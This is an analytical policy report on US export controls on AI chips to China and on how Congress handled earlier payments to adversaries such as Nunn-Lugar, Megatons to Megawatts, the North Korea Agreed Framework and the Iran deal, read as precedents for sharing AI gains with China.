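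Four companies accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips: Tencent with 150,000, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. All four are now on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the total. But according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved the sales. Tencent's share of the total was about 17 percent. Commerce allowed Alibaba less than a tenth of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted.

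Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. None had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July a Commerce official told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue. A quarter of the $2.4 billion is $600 million. Nvidia then stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had approved.

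Republicans had used licensing records against a president before. In 2021, when Joe Biden was president, the same committee released figures showing that Commerce had approved 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, as Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported. Commerce objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" would politicise its decisions. Michael McCaul of Texas, the committee's top Republican, said the figures showed a need for stricter enforcement. This time he criticised a president of his own party, telling Fox News, "We are arming China by selling these chips," as quoted in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

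### The three bills

By the time Mast published the records, the Senate's version of the new defence bill already contained three measures on chips.

Banks sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Trump already forbids those sales, so the ban would mainly stop him or a successor from allowing them. Commerce could still license sales of weaker chips, but it could not give blanket approvals. It would also have to certify to Congress that each sale would not leave American buyers short or give unauthorised users remote access to the chips. Banks's announcement, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), presents the act as reinforcing the president's policy, which lets Republicans vote to limit Trump without appearing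 to oppose him.

The ban's duration is unclear. The July version set it at 18 months, and Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that a revised version would make it permanent. A few days later, Eastland said the ban would last at least 18 months.

The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling. The Commerce Department would have to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the stock, and exporters would have to report any chips that were diverted. The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. The United States would first ask allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of this equipment to China, and would apply its own controls to their companies if they refused. This matters to ASML, a Dutch manufacturer that expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. An earlier draft banned such companies from servicing restricted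 machines already in China, but in a late concession, negotiators agreed to allow it with Washington's permission.

These ideas were popular in Congress well before the autumn. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42–0, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The chipmakers' trade associations lobbied hard against the bills, which the Chinese government said would disrupt the world's semiconductor supply.

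When Xi visited Washington in September, Senate Democrats held a press conference to demand votes on the bills. Chuck Schumer, their leader, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". This is a form of the appeasement charge, the accusation that a concession rewards an adversary and invites further demands. The White House replied that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while Biden let critical technology flow abroad. Each party accuses the other of being soft on China over chips, so a president of either party who proposed to share AI gains could expect the same accusation.

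### The scandal and the election

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped to get restricted chips into China.

The Republicans lost the midterm elections of 3 November. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, but they could as easily have had jobs or electricity bills in mind as China. The election changed control of Congress more than its position on chips. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who is set to become speaker of the House, promised to fight for the restrictions, and the outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, also supported adding chip restrictions.

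The scandal probably had more effect on the administration. On 16 November Commerce issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' rental of computing power from data centres in other countries, a practice Nvidia had lobbied to protect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in about twenty other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Trump still defended selling China less advanced chips, calling it "a good thing, not a bad thing" in remarks quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department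 moves to curb remote access*.

Trump had not endorsed the three bills by then. But the White House had added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act and given technical advice on MATCH, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. A year earlier, the White House had worked with Nvidia to remove a milder measure.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, told him that "Profit will never come before patriotism" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Warren said the affair was beside the point. She asked how Huang had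 spent years raising profits by endangering national security, and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Shortly before the hearing began, Scott agreed to include all three bills in the final defence bill. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, he was the last congressional leader whose approval the bills needed. They were likely to become law, but when Eastland wrote, the negotiators had not yet released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Trump could veto the whole package, but Congress overrode his veto of the defence bill at the end of his first term.

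The scandal alone does not explain this result. The Senate had put the AI OVERWATCH Act into its bill in July, more than three months before the story broke, and the committee vote of 42 to 0 came even earlier. The scandal most likely helped by weakening the resistance that had defeated Banks in 2025, when there was no such scandal and GAIN AI failed. Nvidia's chief executive was in no position to lobby senators who were about to question him under oath, and the White House had reason to avoid appearing to protect him.

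### Whether sales preserve American influence

Supporters of the sales say that a country that builds its AI on American chips will tend to use American software and will depend on American suppliers. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, makes this case in the conservative outlet Townhall. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. By the time Congress relaxed the controls nearly 15 years later, the Pentagon and the State Department had concluded that the controls were harming national security.

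Tiahrt fears the same will happen with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and he argues that American restrictions gave it the opportunity. Export sales also help Nvidia pay for the research that keeps it ahead.

The satellite example shows how hard it is to repeal a control once Congress has written it into law. It is weaker evidence that selling chips would keep China dependent, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to avoid dependence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If that is right, Huawei would have grown quickly even if Washington had licensed every chip Nvidia wanted to sell.

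Chinese companies got permission to buy hundreds of thousands of H200 chips but received only some of them before Nvidia stopped deliveries, within a year of Trump's decision to allow the sales. This gave Beijing another reason to doubt that Washington would keep a promise of AI benefits for a decade.

### What the two governments did agree on

The US and China reached other agreements on AI despite the quarrel over chips. After the September summit, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

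Bessent told CNBC in November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the principle as "no major military operation" starting without a human involved, and said it would not affect the competition between the two countries. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the idea but that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice unless somebody defined which decisions humans must make.

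Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that people and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump, from the other party, kept the principle and extended it. It probably helped that the understanding requires no spending or vote, and that neither country has to give up anything it has said it wants.

No published account of the September or November agreements mentions either side paying the other, sharing AI revenue, or promising access to AI systems. The dialogue is supposed to cover the "risks and benefits" of AI, so the two sides could discuss sharing later. But the administration would be raising the subject with a Congress that is trying to reduce what China gets.

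Some members of Congress want far more restraint than either government has offered. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties recently formed a caucus on AI safety, though they also want to preserve America's lead. These members might support a deal in which both countries slowed down, but none of them has proposed paying China for it.

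### From chips to money

The chip dispute is the closest thing to a test of how Congress would treat a plan to share AI gains, but selling chips differs in important ways from sharing money.

Most obviously, chips add directly to China's ability to build AI. In Grieco's formula, *k* measures how much someone minds a rival gaining more, and a legislator with a *k* of 1 supports a deal only if China gains less than twice as much as America. Suppose Nvidia and the government together gain $2 billion from a batch of chips, and she thinks China gains $5 billion. She would oppose the sale. Raising the government's share from 25 to 50 percent would not change her mind, because the extra money would come from Nvidia and America's total gain would still be $2 billion. She would support the sale if the Chinese buyers paid $1 billion more, since America would then gain $3 billion and China $4 billion.

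However, hardly anyone in Congress has asked for a higher price. Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut". This suggests he and his colleagues see the chips as a military danger that no payment could offset. If so, they might object less to sending China money, which it could spend on pensions. But opponents of the payment would certainly point out that China could also spend it on chips and chip factories.

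The sales also required nothing from China except payment. A sharing agreement would require China to stop or limit its most dangerous AI work, presumably under inspection, and a senator who voted for one could point to what America had received in return. No bill in the past two years has tested how much Congress would value that. Much of the anger in November and December was about Nvidia's profits, smuggling and a suspected spy, and a public agreement between governments might provoke less anger of that kind. The dispute may therefore make Congress look more hostile to sharing money than it is.

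But the chip sales had advantages that a payment to China would lack. One of the world's most valuable companies spent heavily to defend them, whereas a cash transfer would have no such lobby. The money also flowed to the United States. And Trump could start the sales alone, so legislators who opposed them had to pass a law to stop him. They failed in 2025 and took until the end of 2026 to come close. A payment would itself require a law, so it would fail unless Congress acted.

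This last difference probably matters most. If Trump had needed a vote to let Nvidia sell the H200, he might well have lost it, even with Nvidia's lobbying and a share of the revenue to help him. His position would be weaker if he asked Congress for $10 billion to send to Beijing. So starting to pay China would probably be harder than the dispute suggests, even if many members dislike sending money less than they dislike sending chips.

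The new restrictions would also limit what a later president could offer, including credit for American cloud computing. Under the November rule, Commerce would have to license the chips for a Chinese company before it could use a large cluster. A president could relax that rule, as Trump relaxed the one on the H200. If Congress passes the AI OVERWATCH Act with its provisions on remote access, a president who wanted to trade computing power for restraint might first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

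## How earlier payments to adversaries were approved and how they ended

Since 1991 the United States has made four large arms-control deals in which a current or former enemy received money, fuel or equipment in return for restraint. The two with Russia each lasted about twenty years, the one with North Korea lasted eight, and the one with Iran lasted less than three.

### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

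In August 1991 hard-line officials tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union began to break up with roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to use part of the American defence budget to help the Soviets. He called this "defense by different means", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, objected that the plan would break a budget agreement, and Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it a raid on the defence budget.

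That autumn Aspin and his Senate counterpart, Sam Nunn, added the idea to the annual defence bill. Their plan let President George H. W. Bush use up to $1 billion of Pentagon money for food, medicine and military conversion, which included retraining Soviet officers. Americans were worried about a recession, and the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Warn They May Drop Soviet Aid Package* (1991) reported that Dole's spokesman called the plan "a golden parachute for Communist airmen". Some Democrats objected too, including Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, who said defence companies in his state had laid off thousands of people. Bush's aides had secretly negotiated the plan with Nunn and Aspin, but Bush would say only that he had no objection.

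Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan on 13 November. Nunn said colleagues in both parties privately agreed with it but that their constituents were telling them to "take care of our own needs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*.

Twelve days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let Bush spend up to $500 million on dismantling Soviet weapons. Hours after that, it voted 87 to 7 for a $200 million airlift of food and medicine (the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*). The final law allowed $400 million for dismantling the weapons.

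Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* attributes the first failure largely to Bush's silence and to the impression that the money was humanitarian aid. For the next attempt, Nunn had a Republican partner, Richard Lugar of Indiana, and they described the money as protection against "loose nukes", Soviet weapons that somebody might steal, sell or seize. A Harvard study published that month supported them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'*. They dropped the plan to retrain officers and moved the food aid to a separate vote. The White House now supported the bill, and leaders of both parties agreed to stop using the subject against each other.

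Nobody can tell which change mattered most, because they all came within two weeks. But the recession had not ended and the senators were the same, so their opposition to paying Moscow was evidently much weaker than it had looked.

The law, the U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991), contained a good deal for sceptics. The money came out of existing defence funds. The president had to give Congress 15 days' notice before committing any of it, and had to certify that each recipient was committed to six things:

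- spending substantial resources of its own on dismantling weapons
- forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs
- keeping material from old warheads out of new ones
- helping the United States verify the destruction
- complying with arms-control agreements
- respecting human rights

The law directed the president to seek repayment in oil or minerals where he thought it appropriate. It also called for the work to use "United States technology and United States technicians" as far as feasible.

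The Pentagon spent most of the money on American contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003). The contractors supplied equipment and expertise, so Nunn could tell critics that "we are not furnishing cash to the Russians". This also gave American companies a financial interest in the programme. In 2011 Bechtel, Parsons, Raytheon and URS won contracts worth up to $950 million in total, according to GovConWire's *Bechtel, Raytheon, URS, Parsons to Work on Defense Threat Reduction Agency Project* (2011).

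Hiring Americans slowed the programme, though. The Pentagon used its standard contracting rules, and the governments took years to negotiate the agreements that let the work begin. After three years the Pentagon had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided, and its authority to spend $329 million had lapsed. Legislators who had voted for the programme complained that they saw few results. It is also unclear how much the contractors' support helped. The Congressional Research Service gives more credit to Senators Nunn, Lugar and Pete Domenici, who kept defending the programme when the House tried to cut it.

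Congress nonetheless provided between $300 million and $476 million in nearly every year up to 2004. By then, critics mainly complained that the money subsidised Russia's military. Gerald Solomon, a Republican from New York, argued in 1996 that paying Russia to scrap old missiles let it spend its own money on new ones.

The strength of that objection depends on what Russia would have done without the aid. Suppose that scrapping a batch of missiles costs $300 million and that Russia would have spent $100 million on it anyway. If the United States pays the whole bill, Russia has an extra $100 million for new missiles, and only the other $200 million buys additional dismantling. Russia had scrapped many missiles before much aid arrived, so the programme's supporters were only partly right that it would otherwise have left the old weapons in place. The Clinton administration did not dispute that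 Russia could probably have met its treaty limits alone, though more slowly and less safely.

The promise of American money may have done more than the money itself to persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the Soviet warheads they had inherited. The three agreed in 1992 to return the warheads to Russia but then began to hesitate, partly over the cost of dismantling the missiles and bases. All three gave up the warheads after Clinton promised to help pay. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that little of the aid had been delivered by 1995. So the three governments seem to have acted on the promise before they knew whether Congress would keep funding it, although they also had other reasons to give up the weapons.

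Congress kept narrowing what the programme could pay for. In the 1996 budget it banned spending on housing for retired officers. The administration protested that some former Soviet republics could not legally disband a missile unit until its officers had homes, and legislators replied that the money could house American veterans. Congress then banned spending on environmental clean-up, job retraining and the conversion of arms factories. For two years it also refused to fund a plant for destroying chemical weapons.

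The conditions did not stop the programme either. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration refused to certify that Russia was complying with its agreements on chemical and biological weapons, which held up some of the funds. It then asked Congress to let it waive the certification requirement, and Congress agreed.

Russia ended the joint nuclear work. When the agreement covering the work was about to expire, Moscow said it was "not consistent with our ideas" about how the two countries should cooperate. A narrower agreement in June 2013 ended the work with Russia's defence ministry, according to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015). In December 2014, nine months after annexing Crimea, Russia also stopped most work with Rosatom, its state nuclear company. The same month, Congress voted to withhold the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested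 for securing Russian nuclear material.

American legislators had complained for two decades that the payments were too generous, but Russia, the recipient, found them too embarrassing to continue. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, said in The World's *Relations with Russia chill, and nuclear security cooperation gets put on ice* (2015) that it was "no longer politically sustainable in Russia" to present the country as too weak to look after its own nuclear material. Rosatom said that it would resume cooperation only on the basis of equality and respect.

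### Buying Russia's weapons uranium

In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that the United States could buy the uranium in Soviet warheads and burn it in power stations. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in February 1993, which became known as Megatons to Megawatts. Russia would dilute 500 metric tons of weapons uranium and sell it as reactor fuel over 20 years. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that this was enough uranium for 20,000 warheads.

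Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most reactors use fuel with less than 5 percent. Mixing one ton of uranium at 90 percent with 28 tons at 1.5 percent gives 29 tons at about 4.6 percent. At that ratio, 500 tons of weapons uranium becomes 14,500 tons of fuel, close to the amount Russia delivered.

Tenex, a Russian state company, sold the fuel to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the American government owned until privatising it in 1998. USEC resold it to power companies, so Americans paid for the programme through their electricity bills and Congress did not have to vote on the money each year.

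When the two governments signed the agreement, Russia expected to earn about $12 billion, according to the GAO's *U.S. Purchase of Russian Uranium* (2000). *Megatons to Megawatts*, a page by USEC's successor, Centrus Energy, describes an $8 billion programme. Russia also received natural uranium in exchange for the uranium in the fuel, which it could sell separately, so its total income was probably higher.

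The fuel had buyers across the country. Nearly every commercial reactor in the United States used some of it, according to the NRC (2014), the federal nuclear regulator. The programme met about a third of US demand for uranium enrichment, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). Bunn calculates that dismantled Russian bombs fuelled almost a tenth of US electricity for 20 years.

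The opposition to the government's purchases of Russian uranium came from American uranium miners, and hardly anyone accused the government of appeasing Russia. The miners had complained in 1991 that the Soviet Union was selling uranium below cost. In 1996 Congress protected them by limiting how much of Russia's natural uranium could enter the American market each year.

That limit nearly ended the programme. Uranium prices were low, Russia could not sell its natural uranium, and by 1998 it was threatening to stop deliveries. Congress kept the programme going by providing $325 million to buy some of the unsold uranium, so Centrus is not quite right to say that taxpayers paid nothing. The Energy Department's chronology, *HEU Agreement*, records that in March 1999 a group of Western companies signed a deal with Tenex that brought the rest onto the market gradually.

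Having a private company with a stake in the programme was useful, but the company could also hold the programme up for profit. Once USEC had shareholders, it wanted to pay Russia less, and a disagreement over the price interrupted shipments. The companies settled it in February 2002, according to Philipp Bleek, and later that year the two governments approved prices that followed the market.

The final shipment reached the United States on schedule at the end of 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*. By then the programme had lasted through Russia's war with Georgia and two changes of party in the White House.

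One reason may be that neither country had to trust the other with much. The $8 billion averaged $400 million a year over 20 years, and USEC paid as the fuel arrived, which put far less at risk than a lump sum in 1993 would have. If Russia had cheated or Congress had blocked the imports, the injured country would have lost some months of trade, and the warhead uranium already diluted would have stayed diluted.

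The programme was also lucky to finish three months before Russia annexed Crimea. Power companies continued to buy enriched uranium from Russia on ordinary commercial terms for another decade. But the uranium's usefulness did not protect the trade after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Congress banned the imports in 2024, with exemptions until 2028 for reactors that could not find another supplier.

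### Fuel oil and reactors for North Korea

In June 1994 Bill Clinton's administration was considering an air strike on Yongbyon, where North Korea had a reactor that could produce plutonium for bombs. Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped restart negotiations, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the plant that extracted its plutonium, and eventually dismantle them. In return it would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern reactors that are harder to use for making bombs.

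Clinton did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. He gave Kim Jong Il a letter promising to use the full powers of his office to have the reactors built. If the arrangements with other countries fell through, the United States would provide the reactors itself, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Eighteen days after the signing, the Republicans won control of both chambers for the first time in 40 years.

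Dole, about to become majority leader, had already said that you can always get an agreement if you give enough away. Other Republicans called the deal appeasement and said it would teach other countries that they could gain by starting a weapons programme. But the new majority could not easily stop the deal. The administration paid for the first oil shipment in January 1995 out of Pentagon emergency funds, before Congress could vote on it. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost. The American share, mainly the oil, came to about $400 million.

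So Congress kept the deal alive without ever supporting it. The money it voted often fell short of the price of the oil, and the international consortium running the project ran up debts and delivered late. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of hiding a nuclear facility underground, and that August North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. Congress then made the next year's oil money depend on presidential certifications about North Korea's behaviour. American inspectors visited the suspected site in 1999 and found empty tunnels.

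The reactors fell far behind schedule, partly because of funding problems and arguments with North Korea. Workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. The United States was also slow to ease its sanctions, though North Korea had expected relief soon after the signing.

Two months later American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium stopped its oil shipments. North Korea expelled the international inspectors in December, announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

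North Korea's cheating would have strained any agreement. But officials in George W. Bush's administration had wanted to be rid of this one since taking office. John Bolton, one of those most hostile to it, later wrote that the intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter it. A president who valued the freeze on plutonium might have tried to preserve it while negotiating over uranium. The freeze had lasted eight years, in which Yongbyon could otherwise have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

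No American group lost anything when the Agreed Framework with North Korea ended, because the oil came from the world market and a South Korean company was building the reactors. The Nunn-Lugar program also depended on yearly votes, but it paid American contractors, and senators from both parties defended it.

### Releasing Iran's money

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted intrusive inspections and limits on uranium enrichment. The United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted sanctions in return. Much of the benefit was Iran's own money, mostly oil revenue that sanctions had frozen in foreign banks. The frozen money came to about $100 billion, but the US Treasury estimated that Iran could spend only a little over $50 billion of it, because the rest was already committed or impossible to recover. Opponents of the deal often cited $150 billion.

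Barack Obama treated the nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, which did not need a Senate vote. In March 2015, before the talks had finished, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The letter gave Iran reason to think the promised benefits might not last.

Congress insisted on a say in the deal. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, sponsored by the Republican Bob Corker and the Democrat Ben Cardin, passed the Senate 98 to 1 and the House 400 to 25. It gave Congress up to 60 days to review the deal. During that time Obama could not lift the sanctions Congress had imposed, and legislators could pass a resolution of disapproval, which he could veto.

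This reversed the usual burden, because a treaty needs 67 votes in a full Senate, while the Iran deal needed only 34 to sustain a veto. In September, majorities in both chambers opposed the deal. In the Senate, 58 members, including four Democrats, voted to move to a final vote on disapproval, but they needed 60. The deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators, none of them Republican.

Opponents of the deal with Iran called it appeasement. Mark Kirk, a Republican senator from Illinois, said that Neville Chamberlain had got more out of Hitler than Obama's negotiator had out of Iran. Others predicted that Iran would spend the money on missiles and armed groups such as Hezbollah.

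A separate payment did more damage to the deal's reputation. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran paid $400 million into an American account for weapons it never received. In January 2016 the administration settled Iran's claim for $1.7 billion, equivalent to about 4 percent annual interest over 37 years. Most of the money came from a permanent government fund for legal judgments and settlements, so Congress did not vote on the payment.

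Sanctions had cut Iran off from most of the banking system, so the United States delivered the money in cash. The first $400 million arrived by plane on pallets of euros, Swiss francs and other currencies, on the day Iran released several American prisoners. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the details in August. The State Department then admitted that it had held the cash back until the prisoners were on their way, which made it much harder to deny that the payment was a ransom.

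The settlement was only about 3 percent of the amount the nuclear deal made available, and there was a respectable legal case for it. But the 1979 claim behind it took longer to explain than the pallets of cash, which Donald Trump, then running for president, could describe to a crowd in a sentence.

The review law also gave the next president a regular occasion to attack the deal. Every 90 days he had to certify that Iran was complying and that lifting the sanctions was worthwhile. Trump did so twice, then refused in October 2017, which allowed Congress to restore sanctions through a fast-track procedure. Congress did not act, and in May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal on his own authority. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not address Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

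American companies had little to lose when Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal, because most American sanctions on trade with Iran had remained in force. Airliners were a notable exception. Boeing agreed in December 2016 to sell 80 of them to Iran Air at a list price of $16.6 billion, but it had delivered none when Trump withdrew, and it said it would follow the government's lead. The company might have resisted if its factories had already been building the aircraft. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

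### What may have made some payments last

| | Nunn-Lugar in Russia | Megatons to Megawatts | Agreed Framework | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasted** | 1991–2014 | 1993–2013 | 1994–2002 | 2015–2018 |
| **Size** | $300–476 million in most years, shared with other ex-Soviet states | About $8 billion, plus natural uranium | About $400 million from the United States | About $50 billion of Iran's own money, plus the $1.7 billion settlement |
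| **What America received** | Scrapped weapons and safer storage | Reactor fuel | A freeze on plutonium | Limits on enrichment, with inspections |
| **Americans who gained** | Contractors | Power companies and USEC | Almost none | Very few |
| **Yearly vote on money** | Yes | No | Yes | No, but certification every 90 days |
| **Recipient's conduct** | Doubtful on chemical and biological weapons, then took Crimea | Delivered in full | Sought uranium enrichment in secret | Kept the main limits, but continued its missile programme |
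| **How it ended** | Russia withdrew | Completed | America stopped the oil and North Korea left | America withdrew |

Megatons to Megawatts had every advantage in the table, so we can't tell from it which one mattered. The other cases are more useful because each is an exception to a simple rule. Yearly votes don't always end a program, since Nunn-Lugar survived more than 20 of them. The Iran deal collapsed even though it needed no yearly vote and Iran's conduct was good. Congress kept paying Russia in 2002 even though the president would not certify that Russia was keeping its agreements.

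Both Russian programmes earned money for some Americans and produced physical results. Officials could show visitors a sawn-up missile, and power companies could use the fuel. Freezing a reactor or leaving a stockpile unenriched produces only the absence of a danger, as an AI agreement mostly would.

Contracts for American companies are only one possible reason why some payments lasted. Both lasting programmes paid Russia, at a time when most Americans had stopped thinking of it as an enemy, so any other difference between Russia and the other two recipients, North Korea and Iran, could explain the result. Party politics could also explain it. Nunn-Lugar had sponsors from both parties, and a Republican and a Democratic president each helped negotiate the uranium purchase. Democratic presidents made the agreements with North Korea and Iran over Republican opposition, and Republican successors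 abandoned them. Four cases cannot separate these causes, especially when they were picked because they are well known.

Russia is a poor model for China because it was so weak in the early 1990s. Its economy was collapsing, its government needed foreign money, and Americans worried more about Russia losing its weapons than using them. Russia accepted American contractors at some of its most secret military sites, but it ended the Nunn-Lugar program once it felt strong enough to resent the help. China would feel that strong from the start, and Americans would be paying a country that many of them already think is ahead.

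A purchase might offend both publics less than aid, since the seller is not asking for charity. The United States could, for example, offer to buy advanced chips from Chinese data centres and pay as each shipment arrived. But Russia had stopped making weapons uranium and had far more than it needed, whereas China wants more chips than it can get. China would therefore have little reason to sell, and it could use the money to make replacements.

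## Getting an agreement with a rival ratified

Neither Bill Clinton's deal with North Korea nor Barack Obama's with Iran was a treaty, and their Republican successors abandoned both. A president who wanted a lasting agreement to share AI gains with China might therefore seek a treaty, but the Senate has become much less willing to approve agreements with rivals since the Cold War.

### Treaties, laws and executive agreements

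A treaty the president has signed can go decades without the two-thirds Senate vote it needs, because nothing forces the Senate to hold one. Harry Truman submitted the Genocide Convention in 1949, and the Senate did not approve it until 1986.

A treaty also cannot spend money by itself, so one promising China $10 billion a year would still need House approval. The treaties that gave Panama control of its canal ran into this problem. The Senate approved them in 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary. In September 1979, less than two weeks before they were due to take effect, the House voted down the bill needed to carry them out. It passed a revised version a few days later.

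Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary law, which takes a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for a five-year limit on new missile launchers, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It passed the Senate 88 to 2 and the House 329 to 7, according to *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 study of arms-control votes by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz. A later president cannot repeal such a law alone but can neglect to carry it out.

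An executive agreement that the president makes alone can take effect the day he signs it, but a successor can easily drop it. A 1961 law also bars the United States from accepting a "militarily significant" cut in its armed forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. If a president promised China that the Pentagon would stop using the largest AI models, lawyers would dispute whether a model is an armament under that law.

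Even a ratified treaty may not last, because presidents have been able to leave treaties without asking the Senate. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Congress can try to make leaving harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate consents or Congress passes a law allowing it. Congress could put a similar clause in a law on sharing AI gains, but no court has ruled on whether the NATO clause is valid.

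### Counting to 67

Democrats will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44 in the Senate that sits from January 2027, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67, so either party can block one alone. Donald Trump would need 23 Democrats if every Republican supported him, and 34 if a quarter of the Republicans refused. A Democratic president with the same Senate would need every Democrat and 11 Republicans.

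An ordinary law would be easier to pass than a treaty. If every Republican supported him, Trump would need 16 Democrats to end debate in the Senate, and then a majority in the House, which Democrats control.

Some of the largest majorities for arms control came when a Republican president faced a Democratic Senate. Under Nixon, a Senate with 55 Democrats approved both parts of SALT I by 88 to 2. Under Ronald Reagan, another Democratic Senate approved his missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 to 5.

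### Why a hawk pays less

Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist before he visited Beijing in 1972, and Americans still say that only Nixon could go to China. The usual explanation is that voters know less about a rival than the president does, so when a president who distrusts the rival recommends a deal, they infer that he has good evidence for it. They learn very little from the recommendation of a president who always wants deals.

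In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran survey experiments that varied whether an American president was a hawk or a dove. Hawks who made a conciliatory move towards an enemy got more public support than doves who did the same. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when it came from a hawk and were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage even when the rival did not respond in kind.

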